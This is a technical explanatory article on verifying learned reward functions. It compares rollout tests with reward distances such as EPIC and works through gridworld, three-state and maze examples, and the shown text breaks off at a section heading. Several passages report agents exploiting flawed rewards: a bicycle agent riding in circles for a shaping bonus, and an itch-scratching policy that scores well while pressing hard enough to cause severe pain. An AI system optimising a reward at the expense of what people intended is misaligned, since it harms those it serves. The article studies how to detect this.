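# Reward distances and test runs as ways to check that a learned reward function has been corrected

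## What it means for a learned reward to be fixed, and two ways to check

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or a software agent infers its goal from people. In reinforcement learning, the wider field, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function determines how much it receives. A programmer can write that function for a board game, but nobody can write a complete one for carrying a cup across a crowded table, so researchers have the agent infer it from demonstrations, from people's choices between two runs, or from corrections people make while the robot moves. The learned reward can still be wrong after a correction. Researchers check for remaining errors either by training an agent on the learned reward and watching what it does, or by comparing the learned reward directly with a reference reward, without training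 anything.

Suppose a teacher corrects a robot arm by dragging it clear of a laptop it was passing over. The same drag moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that the teacher could have meant any of these. They trained four models on corrections of this kind in a scene where a cup stood next to the laptop but only the laptop mattered, then tested them with the laptop somewhere else. All four models penalized the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, and none tied the penalty to the laptop itself. If the laptop had stayed in place, the arm would have avoided it and the teacher would have seen nothing to correct. The researchers made the corrections themselves, so the result is evidence of what such corrections can convey, but offers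 little evidence of how ordinary users give them. One of the four models did learn roughly the right thing from a different kind of correction, in which the teacher moved the laptop and left the arm's path alone.

A correction can also teach something nobody intended. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down to bring a cup closer to the table and accidentally tilts the cup in the same movement. The cup's height may now be fine, but whether the learned reward is right depends on what one means by "right".

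### States, returns and regret

A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as the arm's joint angles and the laptop's position. An action a is what the agent does there. A transition is the triple (s, a, s'), where s' is the state that follows, and the transition dynamics T(s' | s, a) give the probability of each s'. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each transition. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

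The return of one run adds up the rewards along it:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much. J_R(π) is the average return of policy π under reward R. A policy is optimal for R if no other policy has a higher average return under R.

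Regret measures what a wrong reward costs. Let π* be optimal for the true reward R, and let π̂ be a policy chosen with the learned reward. Then

regret = J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂).

Both terms use the person's true reward, so regret is zero whenever the two policies score equally well on it, however different the two reward functions look. Losey and colleagues computed a version of regret for their robot arm as the true score of the ideal path minus the true score of the path the robot would plan with its learned weights. Twelve people corrected the arm under two learning rules. One rule updated every weight after each push, and the other updated only the weight of the feature that the push had changed most. When several weights were wrong at the start, the final learned reward had lower regret under the second rule. But regret on the paths the arm actually travelled did not differ overall between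 the rules. People were still pushing the arm during those runs, and their corrections may have made up for errors in the learned reward.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

"Fixed" can mean that the robot behaves well in the cases someone has inspected. This is enough if the task and its surroundings never change. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the agent can then copy the first demonstration and needs no other, even though infinitely many reward functions fit it. In new surroundings, however, the same reward can fail. A designer typically makes sure that the reward works in the training scenarios they think of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that then meets a new type of terrain, where that reward leads to behaviour nobody wanted.

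A more demanding meaning is good behaviour in every environment the robot may meet. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, give an exact condition for one environment. A policy π is aligned to within ε if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where V*(s) is the best true return available from s and V^π(s) is the true return that π earns from there. The condition covers states that the robot seldom visits. To reach the meaning at issue, one requires it in a whole set of environments, for instance kitchens with the laptop in different places. Somebody has to say what is in the set.

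One can also require the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, including the mediocre and bad ones. This matters when training stops early or the agent can't carry out the best policy. The agent then ends up with a worse policy, and which one depends on how the learned reward ranks the policies below the best.

How a reward function ranks policies depends on the environment. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call a transition impossible when the dynamics never produce it. Changing the rewards for impossible transitions doesn't change any policy's expected return. Neither does shifting reward among the possible next states of a single action, as long as the average stays the same. They call both kinds of change S'-redistribution. Under new dynamics, either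 change can affect expected returns. So a learned reward may rank every policy correctly in the training kitchen but lead the robot to act wrongly in the next one. Another may yield a best policy in every kitchen on the list but rank the other policies incorrectly. Whether a reward counts as corrected therefore depends on whether the person checking it requires a correct ranking of all policies or only a best policy, and in which environments.

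Correcting the robot each time it errs does not show when its reward has been fixed. Amin and colleagues analysed a version of this routine in which tasks arrive in any order and the human demonstrates the right behaviour only when the agent's loss exceeds a tolerance ε. Their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of reward features. This limits the total number of mistakes, but the human cannot tell when the last one has happened. Repeated, familiar tasks teach the agent almost nothing, so a long run without mistakes is compatible with a reward that fails on the next unfamiliar task.

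### Different numbers, same objective

Many different reward functions express the same objective, so subtracting a learned reward from the true one can show a difference even when their objectives match.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is the simplest case. All returns grow or shrink by that factor and the order of policies stays as it was. Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and form a new reward:

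R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Over the first T steps of a run, the added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as the run goes on. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run began. Every policy's average return therefore moves by the same amount, and no policy overtakes another. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and also that any other added term can change it unless one assumes more about the environment.

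Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with a bicycle. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discount. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. Going there and back then gains 1, so a rider who does this forever collects more reward than one who reaches the goal. The designer can fix this by assigning potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to successive positions along the road. A step forward still gets the bonus of 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3, so the round trip totals −2, the same as before the bonus. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm on a real case from 1998, in which their learning agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

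Scaling the learned reward is no longer harmless if the robot adds it to a second one. Amin and colleagues consider a lasting reward for good driving that is added to a task reward, such as one for parking. Doubling the driving reward changes the trade-off between the two. In their setting, where rewards depend only on the state, two lasting rewards are equivalent across all tasks only if they differ by a constant.

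*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual measure of the difference between two rewards, the square root of the summed squared differences, can mislead in both directions. It places a reward far from a thousandfold copy of itself, even though the two rank all policies the same way. It also places a very small reward close to its negative, which reverses the order of every pair of policies that the two distinguish.

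What the comparison needs is a pseudometric. This is a function d that assigns a number of at least zero to each pair of rewards and satisfies three conditions:

- d(R₁, R₁) = 0;
- d(R₁, R₂) = d(R₂, R₁);
- d(R₁, R₃) ≤ d(R₁, R₂) + d(R₂, R₃), the triangle inequality.

An ordinary metric also requires that only identical objects have distance zero. A pseudometric drops that requirement, so a reward and its shaped or rescaled copy can have distance zero. If querying the true reward takes a lot of resources, a benchmark's builders can construct a stand-in known to lie within ε of it. By the triangle inequality, the distance from any learned reward to the true one is then at most its distance to the stand-in plus ε.

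*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, a pseudometric of this kind that requires no policy training. Direct comparison needs a reference reward, and outside benchmarks the true reward is rarely available. It can also detect a difference that does no harm. Gleave and colleagues give the extreme case of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies earn the same there, so regret is zero for any learned reward. No distance between rewards can therefore guarantee a minimum amount of regret across arbitrary environments.

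### The rollout test and its two errors

The rollout test is the older check and remains standard practice. The tester keeps the learned reward unchanged, picks one or more test environments, and uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximise that reward. The tester then runs the policy and records the runs, called rollouts. In a benchmark, the tester can score the rollouts with the true reward to estimate regret. Elsewhere, a person judges them, or the tester uses a measure of success, such as whether a robot pressed a button. If the behaviour looks wrong, the tester revises the reward and trains again, often from scratch.

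A good reward can fail this test because training failed. Gleave and colleagues call the rejection of a good reward a false negative. In one run from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, a language model wrote eight candidate rewards for a button-pressing task, and all eight passed a preliminary check. The researchers then trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. A score of zero has at least two possible causes, and the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart: the reward may describe the wrong task, or it may describe the right one in a form that a million steps of training could not exploit.

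The opposite error, a false positive, occurs when a bad reward passes because the test environment never exposes it. This can happen in the environment where the laptop stays in its original place, and any reward would pass in the one that ignores the agent's actions. Ties between policies can produce the same error. Brown and colleagues point out that every policy, including the right one, is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere. A policy trained on that reward could behave well by luck.

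The judging step has weaknesses too. In the same benchmark study, a policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the task's reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Seeing a rollout also may not help people repair the reward. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had twelve people give new demonstrations to a real Franka robot arm. Demonstrations given after a rollout changed the normalised true reward of the robot's choices by −0.016 on average, compared with −0.018 with no guidance, and the difference was not significant. When the robot instead named the feature it was uncertain about, the change was +0.021. Part of that gain may come from the learning algorithm, which gave extra weight to the named feature, but this does not affect the comparison between a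 rollout and no guidance.

### A reward that passes until something blocks the way

An example adapted from Gleave and colleagues gives a precise case of the false positive. An agent can be in one of three states, A, B or C. At each step it can move to either of the others or stay where it is, and its reward depends only on the state it enters.

| State entered | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
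| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

If the agent starts in B and γ = 0.9, the best policy under either reward is to go to A and stay there, which earns a true return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Regret is therefore zero, and a tester would find no fault however many times they repeated the rollout in this environment.

Suppose A is blocked. Under the true reward, the best policy stays in B and earns a return of 10. A policy trained on the learned reward leaves B for C and stays there, earning a true return of 0. Its regret is 10, the largest possible with A blocked. Scaling and shaping cannot account for the difference between the two columns. Both rewards depend only on the state entered, so any potential that turned one into the other would have to be the same for every state. Shaping could then at most add a constant, and no positive multiple of 2, 1, 0 plus a constant gives 2, 0, 1.

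The learned reward is thus fixed in the first sense if every inspected case left A open, but not in the second sense if the robot may ever find A blocked. Even with A open, the learned reward orders policies incorrectly, ranking "go to C and stay" above "stay in B" when the true reward does the reverse. A rollout shows only the policy that training produced, so rollouts with A open would not reveal this error. One test with A blocked would have revealed it, but the tester would have had to think of blocking A.

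## Two gridworld rewards with the same behaviour: how EPIC tells them apart

A tester can expose the wrong reward in the three-state example by blocking state A. Gleave and colleagues also give a pair of rewards that lead to different behaviour when the floor is slippery, even with no state blocked. An agent moves around a 3×3 grid with one goal cell. Under a reward they call Path, walking along the middle row carries no penalty, and stepping onto certain cells beside it carries a penalty of 1. Another reward, Cliff, differs from Path only on one side of the row, where the penalty is 4.

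On the dry grid, where every move takes the agent where it meant to go, the best policy is the same under both rewards: follow the middle row to the goal. Suppose a person wants Cliff and the robot has learned Path, which penalises the edge too little. A rollout on the dry grid shows the robot walking straight to the goal, so the tester sees nothing to correct. Once the agent can slip sideways, the best policy under Cliff is to walk along the top row, taking a penalty of 1 there to avoid the risk of falling off the cliff. Under Path the detour has no benefit, since its penalty is at least as large as the penalty for a slip. In a single choice between a certain penalty of 1 and a chance of losing 4, the certain penalty is better when that chance exceeds one in four. The threshold in the grid will differ, because the agent takes several steps and may slip on any of them.

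Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) gives Path and Cliff a distance of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the evaluator doesn't need to anticipate slippery floors to calculate it. Gleave and colleagues defined two more rewards on the same grid, Sparse and Dense. The two look very different when plotted cell by cell, but their EPIC distance is 0 because Dense is a shaped and rescaled copy of Sparse.

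| EPIC distance | Sparse | Dense | Path | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.368 |
| Dense | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.368 |
| Path | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.267 |
| Cliff | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.267 | 0 |

EPIC first rewrites each reward in a canonical form, which removes any shaping. It then measures how well the two canonical rewards correlate, which removes any difference in scale.

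### Removing the shaping

Gleave and colleagues build the canonical form of a reward R from averages over random draws. Two states, S and S', come independently from some distribution over states, and an action A comes from some distribution over actions. Write m(x) for the average reward on leaving state x, that is, the average of R(x, A, S') over the draws, and M for the average of m(S). The canonical reward for a particular transition (s, a, s') is then

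C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

The terms γm(s') − m(s) are potential shaping, with m as the potential, and γM is a constant. The canonical reward is therefore a shaped copy of the original, shifted by a constant, and has the same optimal policies. Gleave and colleagues' conference slides describe it as the one copy, among many, in which the mean reward on leaving any state is zero. Averaging the formula over actions and next states confirms this, because the four terms become m(s), γM, −m(s) and −γM, which sum to zero.

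Now let somebody shape R with a potential Φ before the comparison. Write Φ̄ for the average of Φ over states. The shaping changes every term of the canonical form:

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γm(s') | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s') |
| −m(s) | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γM | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The right-hand column sums to zero. A higher potential at s' raises the reward for arriving there, and it lowers the average reward for leaving by the same amount once the discount is included. A higher potential at s lowers the reward for this transition, but it also lowers m(s), which the formula subtracts. The remaining averages cancel with the last term. This requires S and S' to come from the same distribution; otherwise Φ̄ would stand for two different numbers.

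Any choice of the two sampling distributions removes the shaping, but some choices make the canonical form fragile. If the learned reward is off by λ on the single transition (x, u, x'), the terms that the formula adds to R change by at most

λ(1 + γP(x)) P(u) P(x'),

where P gives the sampling probabilities of the states x and x' and the action u. With nine cells, five actions (four directions and staying put), uniform sampling and γ = 0.99, an error of 1 on one transition moves the added terms by no more than 0.025. If the sampling always drew the same action and next state, the same error could move them by 1 or more. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad distributions.

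The formula draws S' regardless of whether the action can lead there. This makes the canonical form independent of the transition dynamics, so the result applies to both dry and slippery grids. However, EPIC therefore also evaluates learned rewards on physically impossible transitions, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* points out that their values are unreliable there.

### Correlating what is left

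Multiplying R by a positive number λ multiplies C(R) by λ as well, so the canonical form does not take care of scale. The Pearson correlation does. It is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, and neither rescaling by a positive factor nor adding a constant affects it. To compute it, one needs a set of transitions over which to compare the rewards, and a weight for each. This is the coverage distribution. In the gridworld, Gleave and colleagues gave every pair of cell and action the same weight and let the rules of the grid determine the next cell. If ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over the coverage distribution, then

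D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

A perfect positive correlation between the two rewards gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives about 0.71, and a perfect negative correlation gives 1. A distance of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.86.

The square root makes D satisfy the triangle inequality. When both canonical rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared gap between them is 2 − 2ρ, which equals 4D², so D is half of an ordinary straight-line distance. The inequality can fail if 1 − ρ is used as the distance instead. For example, if R₁ and R₂ have a correlation of 0.5, and so do R₂ and R₃, then R₁ and R₃ can have a correlation of −0.5. The distance from R₁ to R₃ would then be 1.5, more than the sum of the other two distances, which are 0.5 each.

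The correlation is undefined if either canonical reward is constant over the coverage distribution, because calculating it would mean dividing by a standard deviation of zero. This happens with a reward that is zero everywhere or consists only of shaping.

One can check the figure for Path and Cliff by hand. Let Path give 4 for entering the goal, −1 for entering any of four other cells and 0 for the remaining four. Cliff lowers two of the −1 cells to −4. These values come from working backwards from the published distances, and they reproduce every distance in the table that involves Sparse, Path and Cliff. Since the rewards depend only on the cell the agent enters, m is the same for every cell, and canonicalising does no more than subtract the mean. If bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it is, uniform coverage enters each cell equally often. Path has mean 0 and Cliff has mean −2/3.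 Summed over the nine cells, the squared deviations come to 20 for Path and 46 for Cliff, and the products of the deviations to 26. So

ρ = 26/√(20 × 46) ≈ 0.857 and D ≈ 0.267.

The distance between Path and Cliff comes entirely from the two cliff cells. If the coverage distribution had come from an agent that follows the middle row and never enters those cells, the two rewards would have matched on every transition in it, and their distance would have been 0.

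### The three-state example, and what coverage leaves out

The same calculation works for states A, B and C, where the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. Both sets of rewards average 1, so with uniform sampling their canonical forms are 1, 0, −1 and 1, −1, 0. Under uniform coverage, the covariance is 1/3 and both variances are 2/3, so ρ = 1/2 and D = √(0.5/2) = 0.5.

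The example also shows the canonical form undoing a misleading piece of shaping. Take the true reward, with γ = 0.9, and shape it with a potential of 10 at C and 0 elsewhere. Moving from A to C now pays 0 + 9 = 9, far more than the 2 for staying in A, and someone reading the list of rewards would conclude that the agent ought to head for C. But leaving C has become expensive: moving from C to A pays 2 − 10 = −8, and staying in C pays −1. The average reward on leaving is 4 for A, 4 for B and −6 for C, with an overall average of 2/3. The canonical reward for moving from A to C is

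9 + 0.9 × (−6) − 4 − 0.9 × 2/3 = −1,

exactly as before the shaping. The other eight transitions also return to their old canonical values, so the distance to the learned reward remains 0.5.

Everything changes if the coverage distribution leaves out a state.

| States entered in the coverage distribution | ρ | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| only A and B | 1 | 0 |
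| only A and C | 1 | 0 |
| only B and C | −1 | 1 |

If the comparison covers only A and B, the correlation is perfect, because two points always lie on a straight line and both rewards are higher for A than for B. The learned reward is still higher for C than for B. A tester who collected transitions from a robot that never entered C would get a distance of zero and might think the reward had been corrected.

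Leaving a state out of the coverage distribution affects the distance differently from including it rarely. If 50% of transitions enter A, 49% enter B and only 1% enter C, the distance is already 0.15. But you can't tell from that value that the reward has reversed the order of two of the three states.

Gleave and colleagues say in their slides that narrow coverage overestimates similarity and broad coverage underestimates it. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, because testers usually collect narrow data near the behaviour they want, where the learned reward has been corrected most. The last row of the table is an exception, because restricting coverage to B and C makes the distance between the two rewards as large as possible, even though A is best under both.

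### Two simpler distances

A tester can avoid computing the canonical form by comparing total returns instead. The tester records some runs, computes each run's return under both rewards and takes the Pearson distance between the two lists. Gleave and colleagues call this Episode Return Correlation (ERC) and used it as a baseline. Shaping changes the return of a long run by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If all runs start in the same state, this change is constant and doesn't affect the distance. If they start in different states, shaping can push the distance towards 0 or 1. For example, if half the runs start in X and half in Y, and both rewards are given the same huge potential at X, a run's starting state determines almost all of its return. The two lists then correlate nearly perfectly, and the distance falls towards 0 whatever the original rewards were. If one reward is given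 a huge positive potential at X and the other a huge negative one, the distance rises towards 1.

Another baseline, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), searches the shaped and rescaled copies of one reward for the copy closest to the other reward. This search can be exact in a small tabular environment. In larger environments, it requires training a neural network to represent the shaping potential, and it may not find the closest copy.

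The researchers tried all three distances on PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. EPIC's estimated distance between equivalent rewards was less than 0.001. For one equivalent pair, ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC gave 0.58, so a tester relying on either would have rejected a good reward.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ERC was better than EPIC at showing whether two rewards favoured the same direction of movement. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between every running reward and every backflipping reward, which corresponds to no correlation. ERC gave 0.37 or 0.47 when the two rewards favoured the same direction, and 0.88 or 0.93 when they favoured opposite directions. This is probably because EPIC compares transitions one at a time, whereas the shared direction shows up in the total reward over a run. Gleave and colleagues still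 advise against using ERC alone, because its results can be very misleading when one reward contains shaping.

In environments too large for a table, EPIC uses two batches of samples. The first contains transitions drawn from the coverage distribution, and the second contains states and actions used to estimate the averages in the canonical form. With 4,096 samples in each batch, this takes 4,096 × 4,096, or about 17 million, evaluations of the reward. On PointMass, 25 comparisons among five rewards took 17 seconds, and the widest 95% confidence interval was 0.023. The researchers estimated that training policies on the five rewards, three times each, would have taken just over four hours. EPIC saves this time only if a computer can evaluate both rewards millions of times, so the reference reward must be a program, as the learned reward already is.

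### What the distance guarantees about regret

A distance of 0.27 is hard to act on unless one knows what it may cost. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound. Let R be the true reward, π* a policy optimal for R, and π̂ a policy optimal for the learned reward R̂. In an environment with finitely many states and actions,

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ).

The left side is the regret. On the right, D is the EPIC distance, and ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K reflects how well the coverage distribution matches what the two policies do. For every transition and time step, K times the transition's weight in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that π* makes that transition at that step, and likewise for π̂. If a policy is certain to make a transition at some step and the coverage distribution gives that transition a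 weight of 1/50, K is at least 50.

The proof rests on comparing each policy's returns under the two rewards. At any one step, the expected reward of π* under R differs from that under R̂ by at most K times Δ, the average absolute difference between the two rewards over the coverage distribution. Adding up the steps with their discounts gives at most KΔ/(1 − γ), and likewise for π̂. Regret breaks into three parts:

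[J_R(π*) − J_R̂(π*)] + [J_R̂(π*) − J_R̂(π̂)] + [J_R̂(π̂) − J_R(π̂)].

The middle term is never positive, because π̂ is optimal for R̂. Each of the other two terms is at most KΔ/(1 − γ), so regret is at most 2KΔ/(1 − γ). When the canonical rewards are rescaled to size 1, their average absolute difference is at most 2D, so the bound becomes 4KD/(1 − γ). Undoing the rescaling multiplies this by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R‖₂, so the final bound is 16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ). These last steps assume that s, a and s' are independent under the coverage distribution, which is true when every triple has equal weight but generally not for transitions collected from rollouts.

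The bound holds under any transition dynamics, including those of environments nobody has tested, as long as K exists there. No rollout offers this. But it is very loose. Take the distance between Path and Cliff, D = 0.27, with γ = 0.99, ‖R‖₂ = 1 and K = 1. The bound is

16 × 1 × 1 × 0.27/0.01 = 432.

If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, and no policy can have a regret above 200. Calculating this lower figure of 200 requires no measurements.

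K = 1 is also the most favourable assumption possible. Probabilities sum to 1, so K can equal 1 only if, at every step, both policies make each transition with exactly the probability that the coverage distribution assigns to it. Both policies would then have the same return under any reward, and the true regret would be zero. For uniform coverage of all triples, K can be as large as |S|²|A|, the number of states squared times the number of actions. In a 3×3 grid with five actions, that is 9² × 5 = 405, and the bound rises from 432 to about 175,000. With this K, the bound falls below 200 only if the distance is under about 0.0003.

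The bound is also far above the actual regret in the three-state example. With γ = 0.9 and equal weight on the nine transitions, K is 9, because a policy that settles in A repeats one transition forever. The true reward has size √(5/3) ≈ 1.29, so for D = 0.5 the bound is about 930. The actual regret is 0 with A open and 10 with A blocked, and no policy in this environment can have a regret above 20.

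For a fixed K, the bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does. This is enough to confirm that a near-perfect reward is safe to optimise, but not to judge one that is merely close. Skalse and colleagues argue that the bound also limits the wrong quantity. They say the loss matters in practice as a share of all the reward there was to gain, and they prove that EPIC gives no bound of that kind, which they call not being "sound".

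The bound also doesn't apply when coverage is too narrow. Under the coverage distribution that contains only A and B, the distance is 0. With A open, both policies go to A and stay, so K exists and the theorem correctly gives a regret of zero. With A blocked, the policy trained on the learned reward enters C. The coverage distribution gives that transition zero weight, so no K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply. The tester therefore has to know where the policy will go to tell whether a distance of 0 guarantees zero regret. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that working out the optimal policies is often infeasible, so they recommend covering all plausible transitions. They would leave out unlikely or impossible ones, since these use up weight and make K larger.

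When states and actions are continuous, an optimal policy may follow a single thin line, to which the coverage distribution gives no weight. The learned reward could then take any value along that line without changing the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that neither reward changes faster than some fixed rate L between nearby transitions. Their bound then has an extra term, which grows with L and with how far the policies' transitions lie from the coverage distribution. Regret still goes to zero as the EPIC distance does, provided that the coverage distribution has at least some minimum density everywhere. A learned reward with a sharp spike, such as a large value in one small spot, needs a large L, so the guarantee is weak for it at any EPIC distance a tester is likely to measure.

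### Why a large distance need not mean harm

No distance formula can give the reverse guarantee, that rewards some distance apart will lead to at least some amount of regret. In the environment that ignores the agent's actions, regret is zero even for a reward and its exact opposite. A large distance therefore doesn't prove that there is a fault worth fixing.

More ordinary environments also refute it. On the dry grid, Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart and the regret is zero. In the three-state example, the distance is 0.5 whether or not A is open, while the regret is 0 in one case and 10 in the other. EPIC leaves the dynamics out of the comparison so that its result carries over to new environments, but this means the distance can't track regret, which depends on the dynamics. A tester who finds a distance of 0.27 learns that the two rewards disagree about some of the covered transitions. To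 find out whether the disagreement matters for a particular robot, the tester has to check whether the robot could slip in its surroundings.

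## Learned rewards in a maze, and one built to look correct

The gridworld rewards were written by hand. Gleave and colleagues also measured EPIC distances for learned rewards and trained policies on the same rewards, so the two checks can be compared. They used PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point mass has to get around a wall to reach a goal.

The maze comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which tests whether a learned reward still works when the surroundings change. The way round the wall is on the left in the training maze, and in the test maze the wall has moved so that the way round is on the right. A policy that repeats its old route runs into the wall, but a reward that expresses "reach the goal" should work in both mazes.

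### Four learned rewards

Two of the rewards came from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. Fu and colleagues' version, adversarial IRL, trains a reward and a policy together. The policy, called the generator, produces runs, and a classifier learns to tell the generator's transitions from the expert's. It estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as

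D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where f is a learned function of the transition and π(a | s) is the generator's probability of taking that action. The generator then trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), and so earns more for transitions that resemble the expert's. The two take turns until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. The function f has the form g + γh(s') − h(s). The h terms are potential shaping, and g is the part meant to carry the reward itself.

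In the state-action version, g depends on the state and the action. Fu and colleagues warn that such a reward can reflect the expert's habits, for example by giving a higher value to turning left where the expert turned left. In the state-only version, g depends only on the state. They proved that this version recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, its states meet a condition on how they connect, and the true reward also depends only on the state. In their maze experiment, only the state-only reward consistently got the agent to the goal after the wall moved.

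Gleave and colleagues learned the other two rewards from much richer data. For the regression reward, they trained a neural network to predict the true reward from 10 million labelled steps. For the preference reward, they trained a network on comparisons between five-step segments, 5 million steps in all, using the true reward to decide which segment was better. They learned the adversarial IRL rewards from 100,000 steps of demonstrations by a policy trained on the true reward. Because adversarial IRL varied a lot from run to run, they trained each version five times and kept the run with the highest return under the true reward, which nobody could do outside a benchmark, where the true reward is unknown.

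To test each reward, they trained nine policies from scratch in each maze, each for a million steps with a different random seed, and averaged the true returns. They measured the distances only on transitions from the training maze, under three coverage distributions. These came from a policy that acts at random, an expert policy, and a mixture that follows one of these two policies, with a 5% chance of switching at each step.

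The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000. On this scale, the gridworld rewards Path and Cliff are 267 apart. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
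| Preference | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

### Where the two checks agree

The checks lead to the same conclusion for all four learned rewards. The regression and preference rewards are close to the true reward and produce near-expert policies, while the adversarial IRL rewards are far from it and produce poor ones. Under random coverage, the canonical forms of the preference reward and the true reward have a correlation of 0.99. For the state-action adversarial IRL reward, the correlation is about −0.2, so its canonical form tends to be higher where the true reward's is lower.

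The distances separated good rewards from bad ones in the test maze, even though they were computed without using that maze. Gleave and colleagues count this in EPIC's favour, since the test maze has a moved wall and therefore different dynamics. But every reward that failed in the test maze had already failed in the training maze, so rollouts in the training maze would have predicted the test results just as well.

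In an earlier version of the experiment, the distance would have caught a bad reward that rollouts in the training maze would have missed. In Gleave and colleagues' first preprint, from June 2020, policies trained on the state-action reward scored −6.91 in the training maze, slightly better than the −6.99 for regression, but −28.5 in the test maze. The reward's distance under random coverage was 548. The researchers concluded that EPIC has fewer false positives than rollouts. In the final results, the same learning method gives −30.7 in the training maze, so the maze results no longer illustrate a false positive. The general argument that rollouts can produce false positives doesn't depend on this case.

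Gleave (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, notes that the regret bound doesn't cover the experiment, since transitions collected from rollouts don't meet its independence assumption. The link between distance and return in the maze is therefore an empirical finding, from a handful of rewards in one environment. Copies of each reward saved as it was being learned give some further support, because their distance and regret rose and fell closely together. Both fell quickly for regression and preference, and more slowly and erratically for adversarial IRL.

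Rollouts were too unreliable to rank the good rewards. In the test maze, policies trained on the preference reward scored −5.04, while policies trained on the true reward scored −6.59, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. This gives the preference reward a regret of −1.55. Regret can't be negative when the policies are optimal, so training on the true reward must have stopped short of the best policy. That error of at least 1.5 in the return is larger than any difference in the training maze between the true reward and the two good learned rewards.

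EPIC easily separates the regression and preference rewards, with 95% intervals of 35.5 to 36.1 for regression and 68.3 to 69.1 for preference. It is not clear that this precision is useful, since the preference reward trained better policies in the test maze despite having about twice the distance.

These two rewards also have low distances partly because of how the researchers trained them. Each training batch came from the coverage distribution, the same source as the transitions used to measure EPIC distance. Gleave points out that all the data were synthetic, and expects rewards learned from real people to have larger distances. Imperfect feedback may affect some algorithms more than others, which could change the ranking.

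### Good generators, poor retrained policies

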